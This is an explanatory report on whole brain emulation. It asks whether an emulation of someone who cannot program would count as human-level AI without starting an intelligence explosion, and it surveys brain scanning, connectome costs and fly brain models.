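# Whole brain emulation as a route to human-level AI that cannot program

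## What a brain emulation is, and why one might be unable to program

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as the original would. The running copy is called an emulation or, in more popular writing, an "upload". In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) divided the project into three capabilities: scanning a brain in fine detail, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running that very large model on a computer.

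No one has emulated a human brain, or any other mammal's, so any claim about a human emulation is an inference. The closest existing models are of very small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models of the roundworm *C. elegans* that reproduce some of its basic behaviours, and models of the whole adult fruit fly brain that predict how the circuits for feeding and grooming respond. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

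Emulation interests people who think about AI because it would give them a machine with human intelligence that nobody had to design. What the machine can do, though, depends on whose brain is emulated. A good enough emulation of a shop manager who scores at the median on reasoning tests would reason as well as an average person, which makes it human-level AI by one common definition. But if the manager had never written code, the emulation would not know how to improve its own software.

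### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that mimics another machine at a low level, so that software written for that machine runs unchanged. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains. They distinguish a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which mimics the internal causal dynamics that lead to those results, at some suitable level of description.

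They also give a stricter version. Describe a system by a state x that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, under inputs I, and that produces outputs O by a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with a state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs to within a tolerance when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because the inner dynamics agree, not because G was chosen to make them agree.

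If we took this test literally, no brain could pass it. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two histories have nothing in common. But brains work despite being noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation of the shop manager that met this standard would live through a week she might have had, but not exactly the one she went on to have.

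Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish simulation from emulation, using the example of a large language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. It is still a simulation, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and the model is likely to fail on subjects the diary doesn't cover. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

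The same comparison works for a missing skill. Most language models learn from a great deal of web text, including program code, before anyone tunes them on a diary. One tuned on the shop manager's diary might well write working code in her tone of voice, even though she can't program. That would make it a poor likeness of her, because a faithful emulation has to share her weaknesses.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between whether a model is an emulation and how faithful it is. They propose a "minimal brain emulation", a set of minimum requirements that cover, among other things, the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, and plasticity (the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns and remembers). A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and researchers must still measure its faithfulness by comparing its predictions with the living brain.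 For a "whole brain" emulation, they require at least 90% of the neurons.

Sandberg and Bostrom had earlier ranked degrees of success, and two of their levels matter here. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do, but it is nobody in particular. An "individual" emulation resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. The shop manager's copy has to be of the individual kind. (Above it they place an emulation that can do every task of some normally human job, such as, presumably, running her shop. They leave that level unexamined, along with consciousness and personal identity.)

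### What counts as human-level

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three grades of artificial intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Here, human-level AI means the lowest of these grades and superhuman AI means AI+. Other writers set a much higher bar for "human-level", which changes the forecasts.

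Brain emulation is one of Chalmers's reasons for expecting human-level AI, the lowest of his grades of AI. He argues that the human brain is a machine, a complex system of law-governed parts like any other organ. He also argues that we will be able to emulate this machine before long, by which he means within centuries, and that if we do, there will be AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention stop us from using that ability.

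Each premise has well-known objections. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose deny that any ordinary computation can match human thought. Lucas bases his argument on Gödel's theorem, while Penrose believes the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use the same processes. This reply works better as a defence of artificial intelligence in general than of emulation on a digital computer, so Sandberg and Bostrom state as an assumption that brain activity is computable, or at least that any uncomputable part doesn't affect behaviour. John Searle and Ned Block object instead that a perfect copy of our behaviour might still lack understanding or a mind.

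Chalmers answers that last objection by defining intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. This report uses the same definition, which leaves open whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that a perfect emulation would be conscious, but he is unsure whether someone whose brain is destroyed in the copying would survive as the copy.

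His premise "If we emulate this machine, there will be AI" treats all human brains alike, but his definition of AI includes a threshold. Strictly, a copy of someone well below average would not count as AI, though a copy of the shop manager, with her median scores, just about would.

Chalmers also stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. If the shop manager's emulation ran a hundred times faster than the manager's own brain, it would finish a forty-hour working week in 24 minutes, but it would still be human-level AI.

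### The designer in Good's argument

The worry, or hope, that human-level AI will soon lead to something much greater goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

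Good's machine starts out far more intelligent than humans, so an emulation of an average person does not qualify. Chalmers connects the two through a longer argument, in which human-level AI soon leads to AI+, and AI+ soon leads to AI++ by Good's reasoning. Someone or something has to design the next system at each step. The humans who did this work before human-level AI were AI researchers, so an AI may be as intelligent as a human and still be unable to take over the work.

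Chalmers says the most crucial assumption in the argument is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this a proportionality thesis, and notes that one way it might fail is that more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

He then reformulates the argument without the notion of intelligence. This version requires only a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are correspondingly better at making systems with G, and that we can create a system with more G than we have. Any other capacities that increase with G will then explode too. He suggests programming ability as one example of G. Programming is only part of an AI researcher's work, but if G is programming ability, the shop manager's emulation has almost none of it, despite having average reasoning.

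Conversely, Chalmers observes that an intelligence explosion could start with a system far less intelligent overall than humans, provided it could improve itself or design better successors. He doubts that such systems are easy to find. If they are possible, human-level general intelligence is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to start an explosion, and a machine's level on his scale is a poor guide to whether it could start one.

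### The argument in four steps

The case that an emulation could be human-level AI and yet leave AI research where it was runs as follows.

1. A faithful copy of a person's brain has that person's abilities, and lacks the ones that the person lacks. This depends on whether preservation and scanning can keep whatever a skill consists of in the brain, and on whether anyone can turn the scan into a working model.
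2. Most people cannot program well, and far fewer can do AI research, that is, design, program and test better AI systems. Here the evidence concerns living people: how many can program, and how much of the skill comes from training.
3. So a faithful copy of most people would be human-level AI without AI research ability. (Strictly "most people" should read "most people of at least average ability", given Chalmers's threshold.) The open question is for how long, since an emulation that can learn might take a programming course, and one that runs fast might finish it quickly.
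4. So the arrival of human-level AI does not by itself supply the designer that Good's argument needs. What remains to test is whether emulation leads to superhuman AI by some other road. Chalmers doubts that it does so unaided, because emulation is not obviously an "extendible method", one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

The third step looks the most open to objection. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early attempt to work out the economics of emulation, Hanson (1994) starts from something like the first step. In his example, copies of a contract lawyer are contract lawyers, ready to work without any schooling. But he also argues that if no emulation is trained in a trade, people will make copies to master it, provided that the wages cover the cost of learning and someone will lend the money. Nothing in his reasoning excludes programming. "Cannot program"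 in the argument therefore has to mean "cannot program when first switched on", unless there is some reason to think the inability would last.

The conclusion does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because the human researchers who were working before the emulation arrived can continue their work, perhaps with a new tool.

### Being unable to program, and copying what no one could program

Two claims about programming are easy to confuse. The first is that the shop manager's emulation cannot write software. The second is that its makers need not know how to program intelligence, because they copy an intelligence that already exists. The makers would still need to be excellent programmers to process the scans and write the simulator, but they would not need a theory of how a brain thinks.

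Hanson compares the makers' task to porting a program to a new computer, which a person can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Years later, in an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he described two ways to get an old program's functions onto a new machine. One is to watch the program, guess how it works and write something similar. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new machine imitate the old one so that the program can run on it, and this requires no guessing. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, calls this "stealing" the technology. It suggests that progress could be abrupt for that reason, since a burglar may slowly get better at picking locks but gets nothing until he can open the door.

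Sandberg and Bostrom are more guarded. They think the makers of an emulation need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and might have both without any insight into how they produce intelligence. But they also think the work would be impossible without some understanding of function, if only to know which data matter and to check the model's behaviour. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require knowing more about the brain, or about thought, or both. Copying the brain is attractive because it seems to avoid that requirement.

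Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, argues that a model built neuron by neuron will not behave correctly unless its makers already understand what the parts are for. One of his examples is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses during breastfeeding. Researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain, and the cells were unusually easy to reach, but it still took decades to reproduce the pulses from the properties of the cells. For most of the brain, modellers would not even know what the correct behaviour was, so they could not tell whether something they had left out mattered. His examples show that such modelling is slow and hard, not that it is impossible, but they do count against the idea that the makers could build an emulation without ever learning what its parts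 do.

Either claim can be true without the other. If a team copied a leading AI researcher's brain without understanding how it works, the emulation would be able to program very well, but its makers would have no idea how it thinks. If Byrnes is right, the team that gets the shop manager's emulation to run will have learned a great deal about how to build intelligence, though this would not make the emulation any better at programming. The people who built it might then be the designers that Good's argument requires.

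## Preserving and scanning a human brain

The shop manager's emulation can share her memories, her skills and her inability to program only if the scan of her brain captures whatever those things consist of. Much of that is probably the wiring. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. So far neuroscientists have completed connectomes only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, nearly all by the same method. They preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it up, photograph the pieces with an electron microscope, trace each neuron from image to image with a computer, and correct the computer's mistakes by hand. A human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would have to go through much the same steps.

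### Why scanning destroys the brain

No scanner for living people comes close to showing a synapse. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, and EEG records electrical activity through the scalp. Both cover the whole brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues largely leave them aside because neither can pick out single neurons. An MRI image is made up of blocks, usually a millimetre or more on each side. A block of human cortex that size holds thousands of neurons, so each value in the image averages over all of them and their connections.

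Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a network of 86 billion neurons that researchers at Fudan University simulated in 2024. They based its wiring on an MRI scan of the brain of one of the researchers. The scan could not show which neuron connects to which, so they had to make educated guesses.

Other instruments can pick out single cells in a living brain, but only in small parts of it. In mice, light scatters so much that microscopes cannot resolve individual cells deeper than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes can go deeper, but they damage the tissue they pass through.

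Tracing the finest branches of a neuron requires a resolution of about 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Electron microscopes can achieve this, but electrons barely penetrate tissue, so researchers either cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick or shave away its surface between images. X-ray microscopes can image thicker pieces, which would mean less cutting, but they have resolved individual synapses only under specialised laboratory conditions.

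### Fixation

The first step is fixation, in which researchers treat the tissue with chemicals, usually aldehydes, that bind its proteins together and hold its structure in place. They have to do this at death or very soon afterwards, because cells start to break down once their blood supply stops. In a laboratory, they can pump the fixative through the blood vessels of an anaesthetised animal, which kills the animal and fixes its brain almost at the same moment. Doing the same to the shop manager would kill her, but if researchers waited until she died of something else, her brain would already have begun to deteriorate.

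Fixation can go wrong even in a tiny brain under laboratory control. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* how they prepared the nervous system of a male fruit fly. They fixed and stained many specimens in several stages and inspected each for damage, especially in the fragile neck. They then X-rayed 44 of them to look for subtler flaws and scanned the best one. A team scanning the shop manager's brain would have only one specimen, so it would have to accept any damage from fixation.

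### Two kinds of microscopy

Berg and colleagues used a hot knife to cut their specimen into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. For the next 13 months, seven electron microscopes alternately imaged the surface of the slabs and removed about 8 nanometres of tissue with a beam of ions. This produced a three-dimensional image made of blocks 8 nanometres on each side. The whole volume was 0.082 cubic millimetres, about a third of which was fixative with no tissue in it.

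Cutting leaves small gaps between the slabs. Michał Januszewski of Google Research, who worked on the fly map, explained in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team fills these gaps with a generative AI model so that the tissue looks seamless. This makes the neurons easier to follow, but the filled-in strips are plausible guesses, not observations.

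Electron microscopy also misses most of the chemistry. Its images show the shape and size of a synapse, but they don't directly show which neurotransmitter (the chemical that carries the signal) the synapse releases, which receptors detect it, or which ion channels sit in the membrane. These molecules help to determine whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, and how strongly.

Some of this can be inferred from images. Berg and colleagues trained an image classifier to predict which of seven transmitters a synapse uses from its appearance, using cell types whose transmitter was known from experiments. They had so few examples to check the serotonin and octopamine predictions against that they marked those predictions as "unclear" in the version they recommend for most analyses.

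Expansion microscopy instead makes the brain bigger. Researchers infuse the fixed tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies and let it swell. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, but in tissue swollen to twenty times its original width, 200 nanometres corresponds to 10 in the original. In practice, Zanichelli and colleagues report, the best methods reach about 20 nanometres, which is enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex.

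The main advantage is that researchers can label particular proteins in the swollen tissue with fluorescent dyes to see receptors and other molecules that electron microscopy misses. They have distinguished about 20 proteins this way, though not across a whole brain.

Expansion microscopy has also imaged entire mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopy could, but at too low a resolution to trace every neuron. Separate demonstrations have achieved finer detail, but nobody has yet combined it with that speed on a whole mammalian brain. Large samples also tend to swell unevenly, which distorts the wiring. Tissue that expands twentyfold in each direction takes up 8,000 times the space, so a human brain of about 1.4 litres would become about 11,000 litres of gel, presumably in many slices.

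### Tracing and proofreading

A program then reconstructs the neurons from the images by following each cell's membrane from one image to the next and marking everything inside it as one object. The program sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces (a "split") or joins parts of different neurons (a "merge"). Human proofreaders look for both kinds of mistake and correct them.

For the male fly, 29 proofreaders put in about 44 person-years over three years. At 2,000 hours per person-year, that is about half an hour per neuron, close to the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for a fly neuron. He says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, because it is much larger and has many more branches. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain's Mysterious "Blue Place" and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* describes an extreme case, a mouse neuron whose axon, the fibre that carries its signals,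 is 70.32 centimetres long. That is several times the length of the mouse, so it presumably includes all the branches. At the resolution of the fly map, a tracing program would have to follow this fibre through some 88 million blocks, and a single split would cut off everything beyond it.

Even a finished map has large gaps. Berg and colleagues proofread essentially every neuron they could trace, but only 40.1% of the synaptic connections in their map have an identified neuron on both sides. Most of the rest involve tiny twigs that nobody has attached to a cell, and 84.6 million loose fragments remain. The map is still very useful for studying how circuits work because the large branches are in place. But the "minimal brain emulation" that Zanichelli and colleagues propose requires a complete connectome with verified synapses, and even the best fly map doesn't meet that standard.

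Software is taking over more of this work. Berg and colleagues trained a program on their proofreaders' past decisions and let it attach about 200,000 fragments without a human check, accepting an error rate of around 3%. That saved about four person-years, although it completed only another 1.3% of the connections. Schons puts more hope in PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognize plausible shapes. He says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

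Another solution is to make the neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as a colour code when researchers stain the expanded tissue. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes a method that needs no tracing. The neurons carry strands of RNA to their synapses as barcodes, and researchers extract the synapses and read which two barcodes are together in each one. They have mapped more than 1,000 mouse neurons this way.

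Both methods need living neurons to make or transport the labels. To use either on the shop manager, doctors would have to modify cells throughout her brain before she died. PATHFINDER works on images alone, so it doesn't require this.

### What researchers have mapped so far

The roundworm, which has only about 300 neurons, was the first animal to have its connectome mapped. The team tried to use a computer in the early 1970s, but it was far too weak, so they traced the neurons on photographic prints with coloured markers. They published the result in 1986, and there are now about ten complete connectomes of the worm.

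In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 proofread neurons. The map took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of a fruit fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'* puts that nervous system at around 160,000 neurons.

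Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the final version of the male fly map in *Cell* in September 2026, as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It covers the central brain, the optic lobes and the nerve cord, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. In *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology counts 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and calls the map the largest whole-brain connectome to date. The laboratory also calls it the first to join a fly's brain and nerve cord through an intact neck, though the June map already covered both parts.

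The first complete map of a vertebrate brain will probably be of a fish. Several groups have imaged whole brains of zebrafish larvae finely enough to see synapses, but were still tracing and proofreading the images when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025. One of these projects had cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected its connectome in 2026. In September 2026, Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* still listed the zebrafish larva as a goal, along with the adult *Danionella*, another very small fish.

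At the end of October, ABC Color's *Crean el primer mapa unicelular del cuerpo de un vertebrado adulto* (2026) reported a different kind of atlas for *Danionella*. The atlas shows which genes are active in cells throughout the adult body and where each type of cell sits, but not how the neurons connect. Neurons in the same region had more similar gene activity than neurons in different regions that used the same transmitter. This suggests that a wiring map that marked only the transmitters would leave out a good deal about each cell.

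In mammals, the maps cover only fragments of the brain. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that more than 150 scientists spent seven years mapping it from 25,000 slices, and proofreaders have so far checked only a small fraction of its neurons. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample is 0.00007% of a brain.

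### What a human scan would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or roughly $5 million for the whole animal. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron has therefore fallen 165-fold in about four decades, but both figures are for small animals. For rodents, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

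He also cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Wellcome estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that proofreading by people would cost $7–21 billion. That is $100–300 per neuron for proofreading, well below Schons's $1,000, so even the mouse estimate is uncertain by a factor of three to ten.

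Proofreading and imaging grow by different amounts between a mouse brain and a human one. Proofreading grows with the number of neurons, and a human has about 1,230 times as many as a mouse. Imaging grows with the volume of tissue. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, Zanichelli and colleagues expect the images of a mouse brain to fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes, so a human brain would need 2,000 to 2,800 times as much imaging.

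| Assumption | Calculation | Cost for one human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron costs as much as in a zebrafish larva | 86 billion × $100 | $8.6 trillion |
| Each neuron needs as much proofreading as Schons gives for a rodent | 86 billion × $1,000 | $86 trillion, proofreading only |
| Wellcome's proofreading estimate, scaled by neurons | $7–21 billion × 1,230 | $8.6–26 trillion, proofreading only |
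| The same, with the 80-fold saving from PATHFINDER | $8.6–26 trillion ÷ 80 | $110–320 billion, proofreading only |
| Wellcome's imaging estimate, scaled by volume | $200–300 million × 2,000–2,800 | $400–840 billion, imaging only |
| Schons's extrapolation, with proofreading almost fully automated | about 1,000 × a mouse | about $100 billion |

The project is not feasible if people do the proofreading. At 40 hours per neuron, they would need 3.4 trillion hours, a year's work for 1.7 billion people. If software does nearly all of the proofreading, imaging becomes the main expense. Instead of Wellcome's 20 microscopes, the project would need 40,000 or more, all running for five years, unless expansion microscopy or something else replaces them.

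Schons thinks it will. He believes that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER together could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. His human figure is a rough extrapolation, and it may be too low even on his own assumptions, since a human brain has well over 1,000 times the volume of a mouse's. The figure also covers only the first brain. Later ones would cost tens of billions of dollars, because the microscopes could be reused. He calculates that to map a human brain for about a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron, a ten-thousandth of the current cost for small animals.

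### When a scan misses something

Some mistakes in a scan can be corrected later. If the images survive, better software can retrace them and other people can check the result. For instance, Berg and colleagues revised the cell types of about 4% of the neurons in the FlyWire map when they compared it with their own.

If the fixative destroyed a molecule, or the microscope could not show it, better software can at most help researchers guess at it from what the images do show. The tissue may no longer exist to be scanned again, because the ion beam that Berg and colleagues used removes each layer as soon as the microscope has recorded it.

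Nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs. Besides neurons and synapses, Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell), hormones, gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and several other candidates, and they say that only modelling and experiment can settle the question. They recommend starting with worms, flies and fish, where researchers can collect every kind of data and find out which kinds matter. If a model of a fly fails because the scan left out some receptor, they can scan another fly with that receptor labelled. Flies are similar enough for this to work. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the neurons they mapped to a cell type in earlier maps of other flies.

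Other people's brains could help in the same way with general facts, such as how a certain type of human synapse behaves, but not with the strengths of the shop manager's own synapses. Even among mice, the wiring varies with experience, and nobody has measured by how much. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because their makers will have to pool data from many brains. We could infer little about such an emulation from what the shop manager could or couldn't do.

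A cautious team could preserve her brain with a fixative and wait, perhaps for decades, until work on animals had shown what to look for. Waiting would protect her against a poor choice of microscope, but not against a fixative that had already destroyed something essential. The team would probably discover this loss only when the emulation failed to run, or ran but behaved unlike her, and by then there would be no brain left to rescan.

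## Turning a scan into a working model of the brain

Even a perfectly traced scan shows the brain at only one moment. To simulate the brain, modellers have to add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how its synapses change with use. The scan supplies only some of the numbers those rules require.

### What the wiring map leaves out

Modellers usually write a connectome as a large table, in which each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. If they know which neurons excite their targets and which inhibit them, they add a plus or minus sign. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that this table leaves out how strong each synapse is and how long a signal takes to cross it. It also leaves out the electrical properties of the receiving neuron, such as how quickly its voltage leaks away and at what voltage it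 fires. Ten synapses from one neuron may therefore have more effect than fifty from another.

Some signals don't use these synapses. Gap junctions, which are electrical, are often missing from the maps. Neurons also release neuropeptides and other chemicals that spread through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairings in the roundworm. They also describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. This gave measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because of signalling outside the synapses.

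Modellers can fill these gaps by measuring individual cells with electrodes, but this is slow, so they borrow many values from other cells or even other species. They can also adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches recordings from a living brain, but many different sets of values may fit the same recordings equally well. This method works best when the wiring and the recordings come from the same animal, and very few such datasets exist.

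Researchers would have no recording of the shop manager's whole brain to fit a model to. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that researchers learn to predict function from structure in small animals, for instance a synapse's strength from its size and receptors, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. Nobody can do this reliably yet.

### Simple and detailed neurons

Most models built from a connectome start with the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fruit fly:

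dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its voltage at rest (−52 millivolts, or mV), and g is the push from incoming signals, also in millivolts. T (20 milliseconds) sets how slowly the voltage responds, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how quickly the push fades. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two cells, upwards if the upstream neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

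Suppose an excitatory neuron has 100 synapses onto our neuron and fires every 10 milliseconds. Its first signal raises g to 27.5 mV. The voltage starts to climb, but g decays so quickly that the voltage peaks at about −47.7 mV after 9 milliseconds, below the −45 mV threshold for firing. When the second signal arrives, the voltage has hardly fallen and 3.7 mV of g remains from the first signal, so g rises to 31.2 mV. About 3 milliseconds later the voltage passes the threshold and the neuron fires. A single signal would have needed about 162 synapses to make it fire. If an inhibitory neuron with 100 synapses had fired at the same moments, the two inputs would have cancelled out and the voltage would not have changed.

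In this model the spike happens because the modeller wrote a rule that says so. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations of 1952, which they worked out from the giant nerve fibre of the squid, produce the spike from the behaviour of ion channels:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the incoming current. The other terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of one type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which that channel's current reverses. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, which depends on the voltage. A small rise in voltage opens some sodium channels, which raises the voltage further and opens more of them, until the slower potassium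 channels open and lower the voltage.

A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into many short pieces, applies equations like these to each piece, and lets current flow between neighbours. A synapse at the tip of a long branch can have a different effect from one next to the cell body, which is impossible if the model treats the neuron as a single point. But the modeller needs to know how many channels of each type are in every piece of every neuron, and an electron microscope doesn't show the channels.

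### A fly brain with one fitted number

Shiu and colleagues wanted to know how much a model could predict without any of that detail. They took 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of a female fly's brain and gave them all the same electrical properties, using values from earlier studies of flies. They treated each neuron as either excitatory or inhibitory, depending on its predicted transmitter.

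The model's only fitted number is the 0.275 mV that each synapse contributes. The researchers chose this value so that MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second.

No neuron in the model fires until something stimulates it. The team made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head fire at random moments, at average rates between 10 and 200 times a second, and ran each simulation 30 times, with each run covering one simulated second. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest rate 455. MN9 was among them. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 became active in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them under the real wiring.

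They then compared the model with living flies. In one experiment they activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and used light to activate the same types in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of these made the flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types that it predicted would do nothing, 4 had an effect. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 87%, because most types of neuron have nothing to do with the proboscis.

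The model's surprising predictions are better evidence. Earlier work suggested that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e after their receptor, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong enough, and real flies behaved this way. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed it. The synapse counts alone would hardly suggest such a sharp difference. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the weaker group, but nobody has yet tested this in a fly.

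Experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test. The figure was 84% without the experiment on 106 types, where "no effect" was a safe guess.

The model was not very sensitive to the fitted number. Its accuracy fell to 85% when the team reduced the number by 30%, and to 88% when they raised it by 30%. It was more sensitive to the team's assumption that neurons using the transmitter glutamate inhibit other neurons. When the team assumed that they excite other neurons instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the experiment on 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

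The model brain is silent at rest, so inhibiting a resting neuron changes nothing. For this reason, the model missed a cell type that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that flies need to start feeding. Blocking a gene that cells use to process neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea altogether, so Usnea probably depends on a chemical signal that the model doesn't include.

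So a real wiring map, with very crude neurons, is enough to predict a good deal about two short reflexes. Emulating the shop manager would be much harder. Shiu and colleagues trust only the broad differences between conditions in their model, not its absolute firing rates. Mineault also points out that a fly's wiring largely determines what its brain does, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does comes from learning.

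### The fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, announced that his team had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" and said its behaviour was 91% accurate. The team had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a simulated fly body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model was already two years old and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. It also reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

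Two days after the announcement, the company described the system in more detail in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and uses this to control the body. Two types of output neuron control steering, another sets forward speed, and MN9 starts feeding.

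Those neurons act on the legs only through separate controllers, which researchers had trained to imitate the way real flies walk. The company compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. But the team decided largely by hand how much a given firing rate should turn the fly, and it used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The fly's realistic walk is therefore not evidence that the brain model is right. Activity in the simulated visual system also has little effect on what the fly does, and the company calls it "decorative".

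Eon Systems says that the embodied fly doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour. The 91% figure presumably comes from Shiu and colleagues, who reported the same share of correct predictions for the brain model without a body. Neither the announcement nor the technical account describes a comparison between the embodied fly and living ones.

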